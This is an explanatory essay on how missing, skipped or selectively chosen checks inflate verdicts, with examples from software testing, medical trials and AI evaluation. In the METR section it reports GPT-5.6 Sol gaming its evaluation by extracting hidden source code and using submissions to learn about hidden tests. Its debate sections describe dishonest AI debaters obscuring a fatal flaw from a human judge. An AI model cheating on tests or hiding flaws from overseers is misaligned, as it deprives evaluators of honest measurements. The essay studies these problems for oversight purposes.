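That difference matters most for software that people's lives depend on. According to Knight and Leveson, regulators generally interpret the safety standard for critical systems in airliners as no more than one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, engineers would need three billion hours without a failure to show this by testing, or about 340,000 years on a single machine. Multiplying the failure rates of several programs would require less testing, but it assumes that the programs fail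 independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify that assumption at such low failure rates.

The idea has recently become popular again because language models have made programs much cheaper to write. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with many versions of one specification. If the same model writes all the versions, they may share its mistakes, so their agreement may be much weaker evidence of correctness than their number suggests.

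### Random checks and chosen checks

The detection formula and the rule of three apply to random checks. Suppose a claim covers 1,000 cases and is wrong in 100 of them, all among the 200 hardest. Twenty random checks will miss the error about 12% of the time. Someone who picks twenty of the 800 easier cases because they are quicker to check will always miss it, although the record will show the same twenty passes. Someone who suspects the hard cases and draws all twenty from those 200 will miss it less than one time in a million.

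Chosen checks can therefore be much better than random ones, but only if the person choosing them has a good idea of where the claim is weak. Knight and Leveson doubt that people writing test data usually do, because they are likely to make the same mistakes as the programmers. Random checks have a known chance of finding the error even if nobody knows where to look.

They lose this advantage if the claim's author can predict them. An author who knows which twenty cases an auditor will examine can get those right and neglect the rest, and the claim will then pass however large *p* is. To prevent this, the author has to commit to the claim before anyone draws the cases. The formula also fails if someone repeats a failed check until it passes.

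Even when checks are random, the result holds only for the population they came from. Knight and Leveson generated inputs to match how engineers at Boeing expected the anti-missile system to be used, so the failure rates could be quite different under other conditions. The 100 hospital patients were all at low risk, so the 3% bound doesn't apply to high-risk patients.

### One bad step in a long argument

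Random checks work badly on long arguments where a single wrong step can ruin the conclusion. If one step in a 1,000-step proof is wrong, checking twenty random steps will miss it 98% of the time.

For formal proofs, mathematicians can get around this by rewriting the proof. The method rests on the probabilistically checkable proof (PCP) theorem, which Sanjeev Arora, Madhu Sudan and several other computer scientists proved in 1992. Anyone with a complete formal proof can convert it into a longer text that a checker can test by reading a small, fixed number of randomly chosen symbols, however long the proof is. If the statement is true, a correctly written text always passes. If it is false, any text offered as a proof fails at least half the time, so after twenty independent rounds a false statement has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing.

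The conversion spreads any error across the whole text. Polynomials show how this can work. Two different polynomials of degree 10 can agree at no more than 10 points. If two people each list their polynomial's values at the same 101 points, the lists will differ in at least 91 places, even if the original formulas differ in only one coefficient. Comparing the lists at one random point will reveal the difference at least 90% of the time. The conversion therefore makes *p* large. But it requires a formal proof in which no step depends on human judgement, and the author must finalize the text before the checker chooses where to look.

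Ordinary arguments have no such encoding, and *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) showed how serious the problem can be for them. It examined debate, a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems whose work is too complex to check directly. Two AI systems defend opposite answers to a question. One breaks its argument into smaller claims, the other disputes one of these, and they continue until the disagreement is simple enough for a human to judge. Researchers hoped the honest debater would lead the judge straight to the flaw, so nobody would need to search for it at random.

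When Barnes and Christiano's team tried this with human debaters and physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but nobody is known to have found its factors. A dishonest debater can argue that it has no factors by claiming that there are none below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to say which. The dishonest debater can keep dividing the ranges until almost every step the judge might inspect is true.

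Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to fool a judge, because the honest debater has a much simpler argument. They were more worried about the physics arguments. An honest argument in physics can also be long and depend on every step, so a judge can't reject all such arguments. They concluded that people can trust a large argument only if a random search would find a flaw if the conclusion were false, either because the argument is small enough or because it would take many flaws to make the conclusion false. Writing everything out for inspection may not be possible either because, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, the version that a human could judge may be far too long for an AI system to produce.

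*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a form of debate in which nobody has to find the flaw. One AI system, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller ones, and another, the estimator, gives a probability that each of these is true. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it thinks is too high or too low, and they repeat the process with that claim. A human judges the last claim. The prover gains points if it was right about whether the estimator's probability was too high or too low and loses points if it was wrong, with more points at stake in each successive round.

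Suppose a dishonest prover has made ten claims, one of which is false, but doesn't know which one. The estimator can give each claim a 10% chance of being false. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only ten percentage points and the prover gains little. An honest prover can do better against a dishonest estimator by following the estimator's largest error from round to round, until the estimator contradicts itself or the human judge shows it was wrong.

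The proof that this works assumes that an honest prover can answer every smaller claim correctly and that the two systems have similar abilities. It also assumes that the argument is "stable", which means that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims can't greatly change the probability of the conclusion. If a true claim has only unstable arguments, the prover will lose even though it is right. The guarantee applies on average over many questions, so the judge could still reach the wrong verdict on a particular one. An earlier preprint's definition of stability made its main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 version corrects this.

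Barnes discussed these limits in a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) summary of the work. She was impressed by the mathematics but did not think the method solved the examples in her original post. In particular, the stability condition excludes any proof in which every step has to be correct. Brown-Cohen and Irving say they have not settled whether most questions have stable arguments in practice.

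The number of checks needed depends on how many errors would overturn the claim. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) considers the claim that most published papers support some conclusion. If a debater says that two thirds of them do and the claim is false, at least a quarter of the papers counted as support must not support the conclusion. Checking one of those papers at random has at least a 25% chance of exposing the lie, and eleven checks have at least a 95% chance. But if the debater says that 50 out of 99 papers support the conclusion, a single bad paper would overturn the majority, so the opponent would have to check all 50. Under the paper's proposed rules, the opponent can instead show that the argument is too fragile, and the debater then loses.

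## What happens to a score when some checks never run?

A score that counts only the checks that ran goes up when somebody skips the checks a claim would have failed. In the ten-check example, where nobody ran the four hard checks, the claim scores 6 out of 6, or 100%. With all ten checks, its score could range from 60%, if it failed every hard check, to 100%, if it passed them all.

Skipping the hard checks also makes the score worse at separating sound claims from unsound ones. On average, an unsound claim passes 5.4 of the six easy checks and 0.8 of the four hard ones, for a total of 6.2 out of ten. A sound claim passes 5.94 easy checks and 3.8 hard ones, for a total of 9.74.

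| Kind of claim | Expected score, all ten checks | Expected score, easy checks only |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 97% | 99% |
| Unsound | 62% | 90% |
| Gap | 35 points | 9 points |

Leaving out the hard checks raises an unsound claim's expected score by 28 points and a sound claim's by less than two. More than half of unsound claims get a perfect score when only the six easy checks run, but fewer than one in a thousand would if all ten ran.

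### Three ways to treat a missing result

Anyone who calculates a score has to decide how to treat the checks that didn't run. The usual choices are to drop them, count them as failures, or report the range of scores possible if they had run.

| Treatment | Score in the example | Assumption about the four missing checks |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 100% | The claim would have passed them at the same rate as the six that ran |
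| Count them as failures | 60% | The claim would have failed all four |
| Report bounds | 60% to 100% | None |

People drop missing checks so often that they may not notice they are making an assumption, which statisticians call "missing at random". In its simplest form, it means that whether a result is missing has nothing to do with what the result would have been. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, argues that this is rarely credible unless chance decided which results went missing, as in a perfectly run randomized experiment. The assumption is clearly wrong in the ten-check example, where all the missing checks are hard. Because no hard checks ran, there is no data in the record for estimating how the claim would have done on them.

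Counting missing checks as failures prevents an incomplete record from getting a high score, but it doesn't recover the lost information. With the four hard checks counted as failures, a sound claim would score 59% on average and an unsound one 54%, so the gap between them is even smaller than when the checks are dropped. A claim also gets the same score whether it failed those four checks or nobody ran them.

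Manski, an economist, recommends starting with bounds, which assume nothing about the missing results. For a pass rate, they are easy to calculate:

**lowest possible pass rate = pass rate among the checks that ran × coverage**

**highest possible pass rate = lowest possible pass rate + share of checks missing**

In the example, the lowest possible rate is 1.00 × 0.60 = 0.60, and the highest is 0.60 + 0.40 = 1.00. The difference between the bounds equals the share of missing checks, regardless of the results of the other checks.

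A larger sample doesn't bring the bounds closer together if the same share of results is missing. Suppose the auditor from the previous section draws 3,000 random bills and finds no errors, but can't check 30 of them because they have no paperwork. By the rule of three, the error rate among bills with paperwork is probably no higher than about 0.1%. But if all the bills without paperwork are wrong, the overall rate could be about 1.1%. Drawing 300,000 bills would shrink the first figure almost to zero, but the bills without paperwork could still add 1%.

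The main objection to bounds is that they are often too wide to use. Manski recounts that the statisticians William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey suggested a similar worst-case analysis for surveys in 1954, and that Cochran later played it down because the possible errors were so large. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) makes the same complaint about bounds on a treatment's effect, which often include zero and so don't show whether the treatment helps or harms.

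Manski replies that if the bounds are wide, researchers should accept a weaker conclusion than they would like. They can narrow the range by adding assumptions. For example, a reader who assumes that the claim would pass at least two of the four hard checks can narrow the range to between 80% and 100%. But Manski warns that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions get stronger, which he calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a survey of this research, similarly rejects the "all or nothing" view that data either determine a quantity exactly or provide no information about it.

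How much the width matters depends on the score a claim needs. If it needs 50%, the record in the example is already good enough, because even the worst case is 60%. If it needs 90%, the verdict should be "undetermined".

### A release gate that passed without running its checks

*Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes a real release gate that dropped its missing checks. A release gate is an automated step that blocks a new version of a program unless it passes. This one guarded a set of detectors that look for particular conditions in stored sensor readings. Two checks tested for false positives by confirming that a detector stayed silent when it should, and eight others tested for consistency. In the run Jeon reconstructs, neither false-positive check ran and only six of the consistency checks did. Six of the ten checks ran, as in the invented example, and the gate returned PASS.

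The failure happened in stages:

1. Nobody had set up one of the databases that the checks needed. The pipeline waited for another database to be ready before it started, but it had no such step for this one.
2. The step that loads the data caught the error, turned it into a warning and carried on.
3. Every check that tried to read the missing database raised an error, and the gate recorded these checks as "unavailable". Both false-positive checks were among them.
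4. The gate collected the checks that had produced a result and based its verdict on those alone.
5. It found no violations among them and passed the build after 48 seconds. It was fast because much of the work had never happened.

Two decision rules produced the verdict. The first counted failures among the checks that had a result and passed if there were none. Neither false-positive check had a result, so the count was zero and the rule passed vacuously.

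The second rule tested whether all the available consistency results were good, and it blocked the build only if the test returned "false". The two missing checks had no effect on the test. The rule would have passed the build even if all eight checks had been missing, because the program would have returned a placeholder meaning "no answer", which is not equal to "false".

Jeon points out that each part worked as programmed. Recording a crashed check as having no result was accurate. But only checks with results entered the denominator, so the crashed checks dropped out before the counting started, and no step compared the number of checks that ran with the number that should have. If the gate had reported bounds, the pass rate would have been 75% to 100% for consistency and 0% to 100% for false positives.

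The gate went on passing builds in this way for about two weeks. The repair made several changes:

- The gate now works out how many checks it expects from the definitions of the checks themselves, so the expected number rises when someone adds one.
- It prints the number of checks that ran beside the number it expected.
- The second rule now blocks the build unless the answer is "true", so "no answer" no longer passes.
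- The gate has a third verdict, "unable to determine", which blocks the release just as a failure does.

On the next run, the repaired gate blocked the build over the same six out of eight consistency checks it had been accepting. It passed again only after the team fixed the underlying problems and every expected check ran. The team also wrote eleven tests for the new decision rule and tried them on the old code, which failed six because it passed runs in which nothing was examined. Jeon recommends testing any gate with an input on which every check fails to run, because inputs on which all the checks work don't expose this defect.

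Jeon later found the same defect in a tool built for the paper's own files. The tool searched changed files for details that would identify the system, but it left out deleted files before it counted. When one of four changed files had been deleted, the tool reported that it had checked three out of three. Jeon had read the code several times without noticing the problem, and found a related fault only by running it.

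The case is good evidence that a gate can fail in this way, but it is one author's account of a system that readers can't inspect, because Jeon removed the identifying details. Jeon also examined only the two rules that decided this run and doesn't claim that the gate's other rules had the same flaw. The paper describes eight related mistakes elsewhere, two of them in public software, but Jeon was looking for such mistakes and didn't count the systems that turned out to be sound, so the cases can't show how common the problem is. The repair was also limited, because the new count shows only whether a detector's check ran, not whether the detector works.

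### Checking mainly the people who test positive

Medical researchers face the same problem when they measure a diagnostic test's accuracy. They need a reference test, such as a biopsy, to find out who is really ill, but these can be expensive, slow or painful, so doctors tend to give them to patients whose first test was positive. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of PSA, a blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only for men whose PSA is above a threshold such as 4 ng/ml, so researchers know little about how many men below it have cancer.

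If researchers leave out the people who never had the reference test, their results have partial verification bias. Suppose 1,000 people take a test and 100 of them are ill. The test detects 60% of the ill people (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of the healthy ones (its specificity). Doctors then give the reference test to everyone who tested positive and to a random tenth of those who tested negative.

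| Group | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested positive, all verified | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Tested negative | 40 | 810 | 850 |
| Tested negative and verified | 4 | 81 | 85 |

The study verified 64 people as ill, and 60 of them tested positive. The test's apparent sensitivity is therefore 60 / 64, or 94%, although the true figure is 60%. The test missed 40 ill people, but the calculation leaves out 36 of them because they never had the reference test.

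Specificity moves in the opposite direction. Of the 171 people verified as healthy, 81 tested negative, so apparent specificity is 81 / 171, or 47%, instead of 90%. Here the missing results are mostly ones the test got right. Dropping missing results can therefore raise or lower a score, depending on which ones are missing.

The bounds show how little the study establishes by itself. If all 765 unverified people were healthy, the sensitivity would be 94%. If they were all ill, the test would have detected only 60 of 829 ill people, or 7%. By leaving these people out, the researchers report the highest sensitivity the data allow. They also report the lowest possible specificity, 47%, when it could be as high as 90%.

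Colin Begg and Robert Greenes devised a widely used correction, described in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*. It uses the proportion of ill people among the verified patients to estimate how many of the unverified ones are ill. In the example, 4 of the 85 verified negatives are ill, or 4.7%. Applying that rate to all 850 negatives gives an estimated 40 ill people, so the corrected sensitivity is 60 / (60 + 40), or 60%, which is the true value. The same calculation gives 810 healthy people who tested negative, so the corrected specificity is 810 / 900, or 90%.

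The correction works here because the doctors chose at random which negatives to verify. It only needs a weaker version of the missing-at-random assumption, under which verification can depend on the result of the first test but not on whether a person with that result is ill. Doctors could easily break this assumption by choosing patients who look unwell. If the 85 verified negatives included 20 ill people instead of four, the correction would estimate that 200 of the 850 negatives were ill and put the sensitivity at 23%. That is further from the truth than the uncorrected figure of 60 / 80, or 75%. If the people who agreed to a biopsy were unusually healthy and only one was ill, the corrected sensitivity would be 86%.

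Even with random selection, the correction depends on very few people. Each ill person among the 85 verified negatives represents ten in the full group. By chance, a random tenth might contain two ill people, which would give a corrected sensitivity of 75%, or seven, which would give 46%. The PSA paper tested corrections of this kind in simulations and found them inadequate when there are few false negatives. If nobody who tested negative has the reference test, the correction has no data to use. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* calls this extreme verification bias and concludes that researchers then can't estimate sensitivity at all.

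The problem has been common in published research. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals. An earlier review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 found that 26% had the bias and that their authors had not recognized it. These reviews are old, so the figures may not describe current practice.

Some researchers use a second, less demanding reference test for people who don't have the first. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a large study of lung scans for blood clots in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal scans, but only 57 of them had angiography, the reference test. For the other 74, the researchers checked whether any evidence of a clot appeared during a follow-up period. That is better than dropping those patients, but it treats a weaker check as equal to a stronger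 one. If the second test misses a clot that the scan also missed, the scan is wrongly counted as correct.

### Enough missing results to change the verdict

Missing results can overturn a verdict only if there are enough of them. If the claim in the ten-check example must pass nine checks, two failures are enough to reject it. Four checks are missing, so their results could overturn the verdict.

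Many medical researchers make a similar comparison with the fragility index, which Walsh, Srinathan and colleagues (2014), in *The statistical significance of randomized controlled trial results is frequently fragile*, proposed for clinical trials. It applies to trials that compare two groups on an outcome that either happens or doesn't, such as a heart attack. To calculate it, researchers:

1. Take a trial with a statistically significant result and find the group in which fewer patients had the event.
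2. Change one patient in that group from "no event" to "event".
3. Recalculate the p-value, and repeat until it reaches 0.05 or more.

The fragility index is the number of patients whose outcomes would have to change for a significant result to stop being significant. Suppose one of 100 patients who take a new drug has a heart attack, compared with nine of 100 who take a placebo. The p-value is 0.02, which is significant. With one more heart attack in the drug group, it rises to 0.06, so the index is 1. A trial with 4,000 patients in each group, and 200 heart attacks in one group and 250 in the other, also has a p-value of 0.02, but one more heart attack would barely change it.

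Walsh and colleagues calculated the index for 399 trials in five leading medical journals. The median was 8, and a quarter of the trials had an index of 3 or less. They cite a trial of magnesium for suspected heart attacks that had 2,316 patients and found 24% fewer deaths with the treatment, but had an index of 1. Three years later, a trial with more than 58,000 patients found no benefit.

They then compared the index with the number of patients lost to follow-up, whose outcomes the researchers never learned. Of the 306 trials that clearly reported this number, 162 (53%) had lost more patients than the index. The same was true of 132 trials (43%) when they counted only the lost patients in the group with fewer events. *The fragility index*, a more recent review of 123 head and neck cancer trials, found that the index was no higher than the number of lost patients in 71 of them. That sounds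 worse than it is, because 42 of those trials had an index of zero and would have been counted even if they had lost nobody.

Baer, Fremes and colleagues (2021), in *On clinical trial fragility due to patients lost to follow up*, object that the two numbers are "fundamentally incompatible". The index changes the outcomes of observed patients and keeps the group sizes fixed, whereas finding a lost patient would add a person to the trial and leave the observed outcomes unchanged. Baer and colleagues propose a different index, which first estimates the lost patients' outcomes and then counts how many would have to differ from those estimates to reverse the result.

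One reanalysed trial compared two kinds of heart bypass surgery and found no significant difference between them. Of its 2,403 patients, 33 were missing from the final count, but no possible combination of outcomes for those 33 would have made the difference significant.

A fourth way to treat missing results is to count them as successes. In another of their examples, a trial comparing bypass surgery with stents, one analysis assumed that none of the missing patients had died or had a stroke or heart attack. More patients were missing from the surgery group, so this assumption may have made surgery look safer than it was. The investigators tried other assumptions in a further analysis.

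A more direct way to test whether lost patients matter is to assume different outcomes for them and recalculate the trial's result. Akl, Briel and colleagues did this in *Potential impact on estimated treatment effects of information lost to follow-up* (2012) for 160 trials that had lost some patients but had significant results without them. When they assumed the worst case, in which every lost patient in the treatment group had the bad outcome and no lost patient in the control group did, 58% of the trials lost significance. They consider this case unrealistic, so they also tried milder assumptions, in which lost patients did somewhat worse than the others, especially in the treatment group. Between 0% and 33% of the trials then lost significance, depending on the assumption.

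These figures are better evidence about missing patients than the 53% from Walsh and colleagues, because they come from adding the lost patients back. They also show that comparing the number of lost patients with a trial's index can make the problem look worse than it probably is. Even if the number lost is higher, the result changes only if enough of those patients had the bad outcome, and mostly in one group.

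The fragility index also depends heavily on trial size. Holek, Bdair and colleagues combined reviews from several fields and found a correlation of 0.95 between a review's median index and its median sample size. A low index may therefore indicate little more than a small trial. The index is still easier to understand than a p-value, and readers can use it to see when one or two patients decided the result.

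### Three scores for the same model

Sometimes a check runs but doesn't answer the question. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had this problem in June 2026 when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gives models software tasks and records how long each task takes a skilled person. It then estimates the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time.

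GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and in another it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. METR (2026) detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. A run with cheating doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task honestly, so METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

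| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. METR's standard method is to count runs in which the model cheated as failures. This makes sense for measuring how often the model finishes a task within the rules, but it probably underestimates what the model can do, because the model may have cheated on tasks it could have solved. Counting those runs as successes assumes the model could have solved all of those tasks without cheating.

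Dropping them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the confidence interval is so wide. Its upper end of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

The choice also affects how the model compares with others. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, both from Anthropic. The model would appear far more capable under either of the other two treatments.

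METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors on software and research tasks, but based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

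## Why are the missing checks often the ones a claim would fail?

Checks are often missing for reasons related to the results they would have given, which statisticians call informative missingness. A company may hold back a bad result, a reviewer may skip the parts of a claim that are hard to settle, and someone who retries after every failure may report only the attempt that passed.

### Drug trials that never reached the journals

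To measure how much claimants hold back, researchers need a list of every check that was run, and they rarely have one. Antidepressants are an exception, because drug companies must register with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial they plan to use in an application to sell a drug. For *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner and four colleagues took the FDA files on 12 antidepressants, which covered 74 trials and 12,564 patients, and searched the medical journals for each trial.

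| FDA's view of the trial | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) seemed to favour the drug. The FDA judged that only 38 of all 74 trials (51%) did. The unpublished trials explain only part of the gap. In 11 of the published trials, the FDA saw no clear success but the journal article conveyed one, and the methods it described appeared to differ from those the company had set in advance.

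The published trials made the drugs look about a third more effective than the full set did, with an average advantage over placebo of 0.41 standard deviations instead of 0.31. But every drug still beat placebo when Turner and colleagues combined all of its trials, so selective publication had exaggerated a true claim. The researchers couldn't tell whether the companies had failed to submit the missing trials or the journals had rejected them.

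Turner and a new team repeated the analysis in 2022 for four newer antidepressants. The FDA considered half of the 30 trials positive, about the same share as before. Journals reported about half of the unsuccessful trials accurately, compared with roughly one in ten for the older drugs. Publication still raised the apparent effect from 0.24 to 0.29, an exaggeration of about a fifth, which was smaller than for the older drugs.

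### Choosing which score to publish

Chatbot Arena is a website where people put a question to two anonymous AI models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into a score for each model, and developers advertise high scores. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few large companies had privately tested many versions of a model there and chosen which score to publish. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta in the months before it released Llama 4 in April 2025.

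Picking the best of many scores exaggerates how good a model is, even if all the versions are equally good. When Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, their scores differed by 17 points. If chance variation in each score has a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 identical copies will on average score about 20 points too high.

LMArena, which runs the site, disputed the paper, saying that its policy on private testing was public and open to every developer, and that early luck soon stops affecting a model's score because the model keeps collecting votes after its release. New votes do correct for luck, because nobody chose the version based on those votes, but they don't correct for choosing the one of 27 versions that best suits the site's voters. Meta's high score in April 2025 belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the model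 people could download. LMArena changed its rules afterwards.

### OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released, covering 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 groups and special cases for another 27%.

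The strictest check on a proof is to write it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the results have a complete Lean certificate. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) gives a lower figure of 127 problems, or 34%, and neither account explains the difference. Coverage was better two months earlier. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, released in August, reports that the model behind the results formalized all ten arguments in Lean.

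A missing certificate could mean that OpenAI had not yet tried to formalize a proof, or that it had tried and found a gap. Readers who don't know which happened have no good reason to assume that the uncertified proofs are as reliable as the certified ones. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first.

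OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, with changes ranging from repairing proofs to fixing one outdated citation. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts.

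Hardly anyone can have read most of the 722 manuscripts in a day, so the three withdrawals don't measure the error rate. Townsend expects people to find more errors. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the proofs to be correct or fixable, but thinks some will contain errors, possibly serious ones. An error can also spread, as the sign error did. The manuscript on Hilbert's tenth problem for rational numbers, one of the most important in the release, depends on two other new results that nobody has confirmed.

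The certified proofs have a smaller gap. Lean checks that a proof establishes its formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that this is the statement mathematicians care about. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet done so for the release. They were less worried about the most famous result, which concerns where the Riemann zeta function can be zero, because its formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition.

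Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. These failures matter a great deal for the claim that most people will take from the release, that the model can solve open problems, though they don't affect whether a particular proof is correct. The 372 published results come to about 9% of the 4,000 problems, and the full solutions to about 6%. The true success rate could be higher, since OpenAI may have left out solutions it thought too minor. Leech and colleagues contrast the 9% with the 45% rate in an earlier OpenAI announcement.

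Publishing the total was an improvement on August, when Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems it had tried and failed to solve. But a total doesn't show which kinds of problem the model fails to solve. OpenAI was most open in February, when outside mathematicians chose the problems. OpenAI says it ran a model on all ten problems in the First Proof challenge and shared its attempts (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). Because other people had fixed the list, a missing attempt would have been obvious.

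### Testing only the cases you expect to fit

A check can also go missing without anyone hiding it, because people tend to look for cases that fit what they already believe. In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule he had in mind. They could propose other sets of three numbers, and he would tell them whether each set followed the rule. He asked them to announce the rule once they felt sure of it.

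Many students guessed something like "add two each time" and tried sets such as 8, 10, 12, which Wason confirmed. The actual rule was any three numbers in increasing order, and only six students got it right on their first announcement. Someone who believed the rule was "add two" could have found the mistake by trying 1, 2, 3, which breaks "add two" but follows Wason's rule.

In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (1987), Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha disputed the common view that the experiment proves we look for confirmation when we should look for refutation. They pointed out that examining a case your hypothesis says should fit, which they called a positive test, can easily refute the hypothesis. It couldn't in Wason's task only because every set that goes up by two also fits the actual rule, which was increasing order.

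Positive tests are often the better choice when the thing you are looking for is rare. Suppose 1% of a bank's payments are fraudulent, and a rule flags 1% of payments, half of them correctly. Checking a flagged payment, which is a positive test, exposes a mistake half the time. Checking an unflagged payment exposes one only once in 198 times, because the missed frauds are 0.5% of all payments and the unflagged payments are 99%. In general, if the rule flags a share *q* of cases and the true share is also *q*, a positive test is (1 − *q*)/*q* times as likely to expose a mistake as a check of an unflagged case, which is 99 times here.

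Klayman and Ha's defence is convincing as advice about where to start, but positive tests can only find false alarms. A bank that checks only flagged payments will never discover if it misses half of all fraud. Similarly, doctors who give the reference test only to patients with a positive first result can't learn how many ill people the first test missed.

### What AI verifiers tend to miss

People increasingly use language models to check claims, but models also miss some kinds of error. Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, studied claims that are true in their most prominent part but wrong elsewhere. Suppose a report says that a drug lowered blood pressure by eight points at a low dose and six at a high dose. The claim "the drug lowered blood pressure, most of all at the high dose" is wrong, but a verifier has to compare the two figures to notice.

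Liu and colleagues made about 200 such claims for each of three existing benchmarks, which use clinical trial reports, scientific tables and charts. Eight commercial models were all worse at rejecting these claims than at rejecting the benchmarks' own false claims, by 2.0 to 26.7 percentage points. Gemini 3.0 Flash had the largest drop, from 87.3% to 60.6% on charts. GPT-5.4 never dropped by more than 5.4 points, and the smallest drops in the study are within the margin of error.

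The paper's results suggest that the models check the less prominent parts of a claim less reliably. They don't support the paper's stronger conclusion that the models check only the most prominent part by default. A model that did this would have accepted every one of the new claims, but each of the eight models rejected at least 50.7% of them.

Explaining how the relevant facts fitted together helped the models, but giving them the facts one at a time brought no consistent improvement, so finding the facts was not the main difficulty. Instructing Gemini 3.0 Flash to check every part of a claim made it reject more true claims as well as more false ones.

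Models may also be less likely to question a detail if they can use it. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) tested this by adding invented details to arithmetic problems that lacked a fact needed for the answer. When the added detail in one problem was that Jones was born in Ohio, the model replied that it couldn't work out the total because the problem gave no financial information. When the detail was instead that Jones sold each item for $3, the model multiplied that by 14 and answered $42. Four fairly small models flagged problems as unanswerable 8 to 30 percentage points less often when the added detail was usable.

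It would be unfair to call this a failed check, because nobody had told the models to reject details in the question, and Madiraju acknowledges that accepting a premise from the person asking is normal in conversation. The added details were also unsupported, not known to be false. A smaller experiment on only one model gives better evidence. It changed a number partway through a worked solution so that the number contradicted the problem, and the model flagged the error only 34% of the time. When the number was changed late in the solution, the model reached the right answer 34.5% of the time, compared with 97.9% when the number was missing.

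The same four models also did badly at judging finished solutions, passing 78% to 99% of those from which Madiraju had deleted a required step. Some of those passes are defensible, since a reader can sometimes work out the missing step. But the largest model flagged invented facts 29.3% of the time and deleted steps only 4.7% of the time, so it was better at noticing additions than omissions.

### A panel that confirmed what it could look up

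Fabricated facts were also easier to confirm than omissions in a much larger study of clinical notes. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) examined 565 notes that three commercial AI products had written about the same 142 consultations. A language model proposed possible errors, and 5,898 of them went to a panel of two models from different developers. Each was instructed to refute an alleged error if it could defensibly do so, and a third model settled disagreements. The panel upheld 618 of the alleged errors. A note counted as clean if the panel refuted every error alleged in it.

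| Alleged error | Number | Share the panel upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose or measurement | 115 | 32.2% |
| Fabricated content | 395 | 24.6% |
| Something missing from the note | 1,284 | 6.1% |
| Text under the wrong heading | 887 | 5.2% |
| Plan or possibility written as done or definite | 552 | 4.5% |

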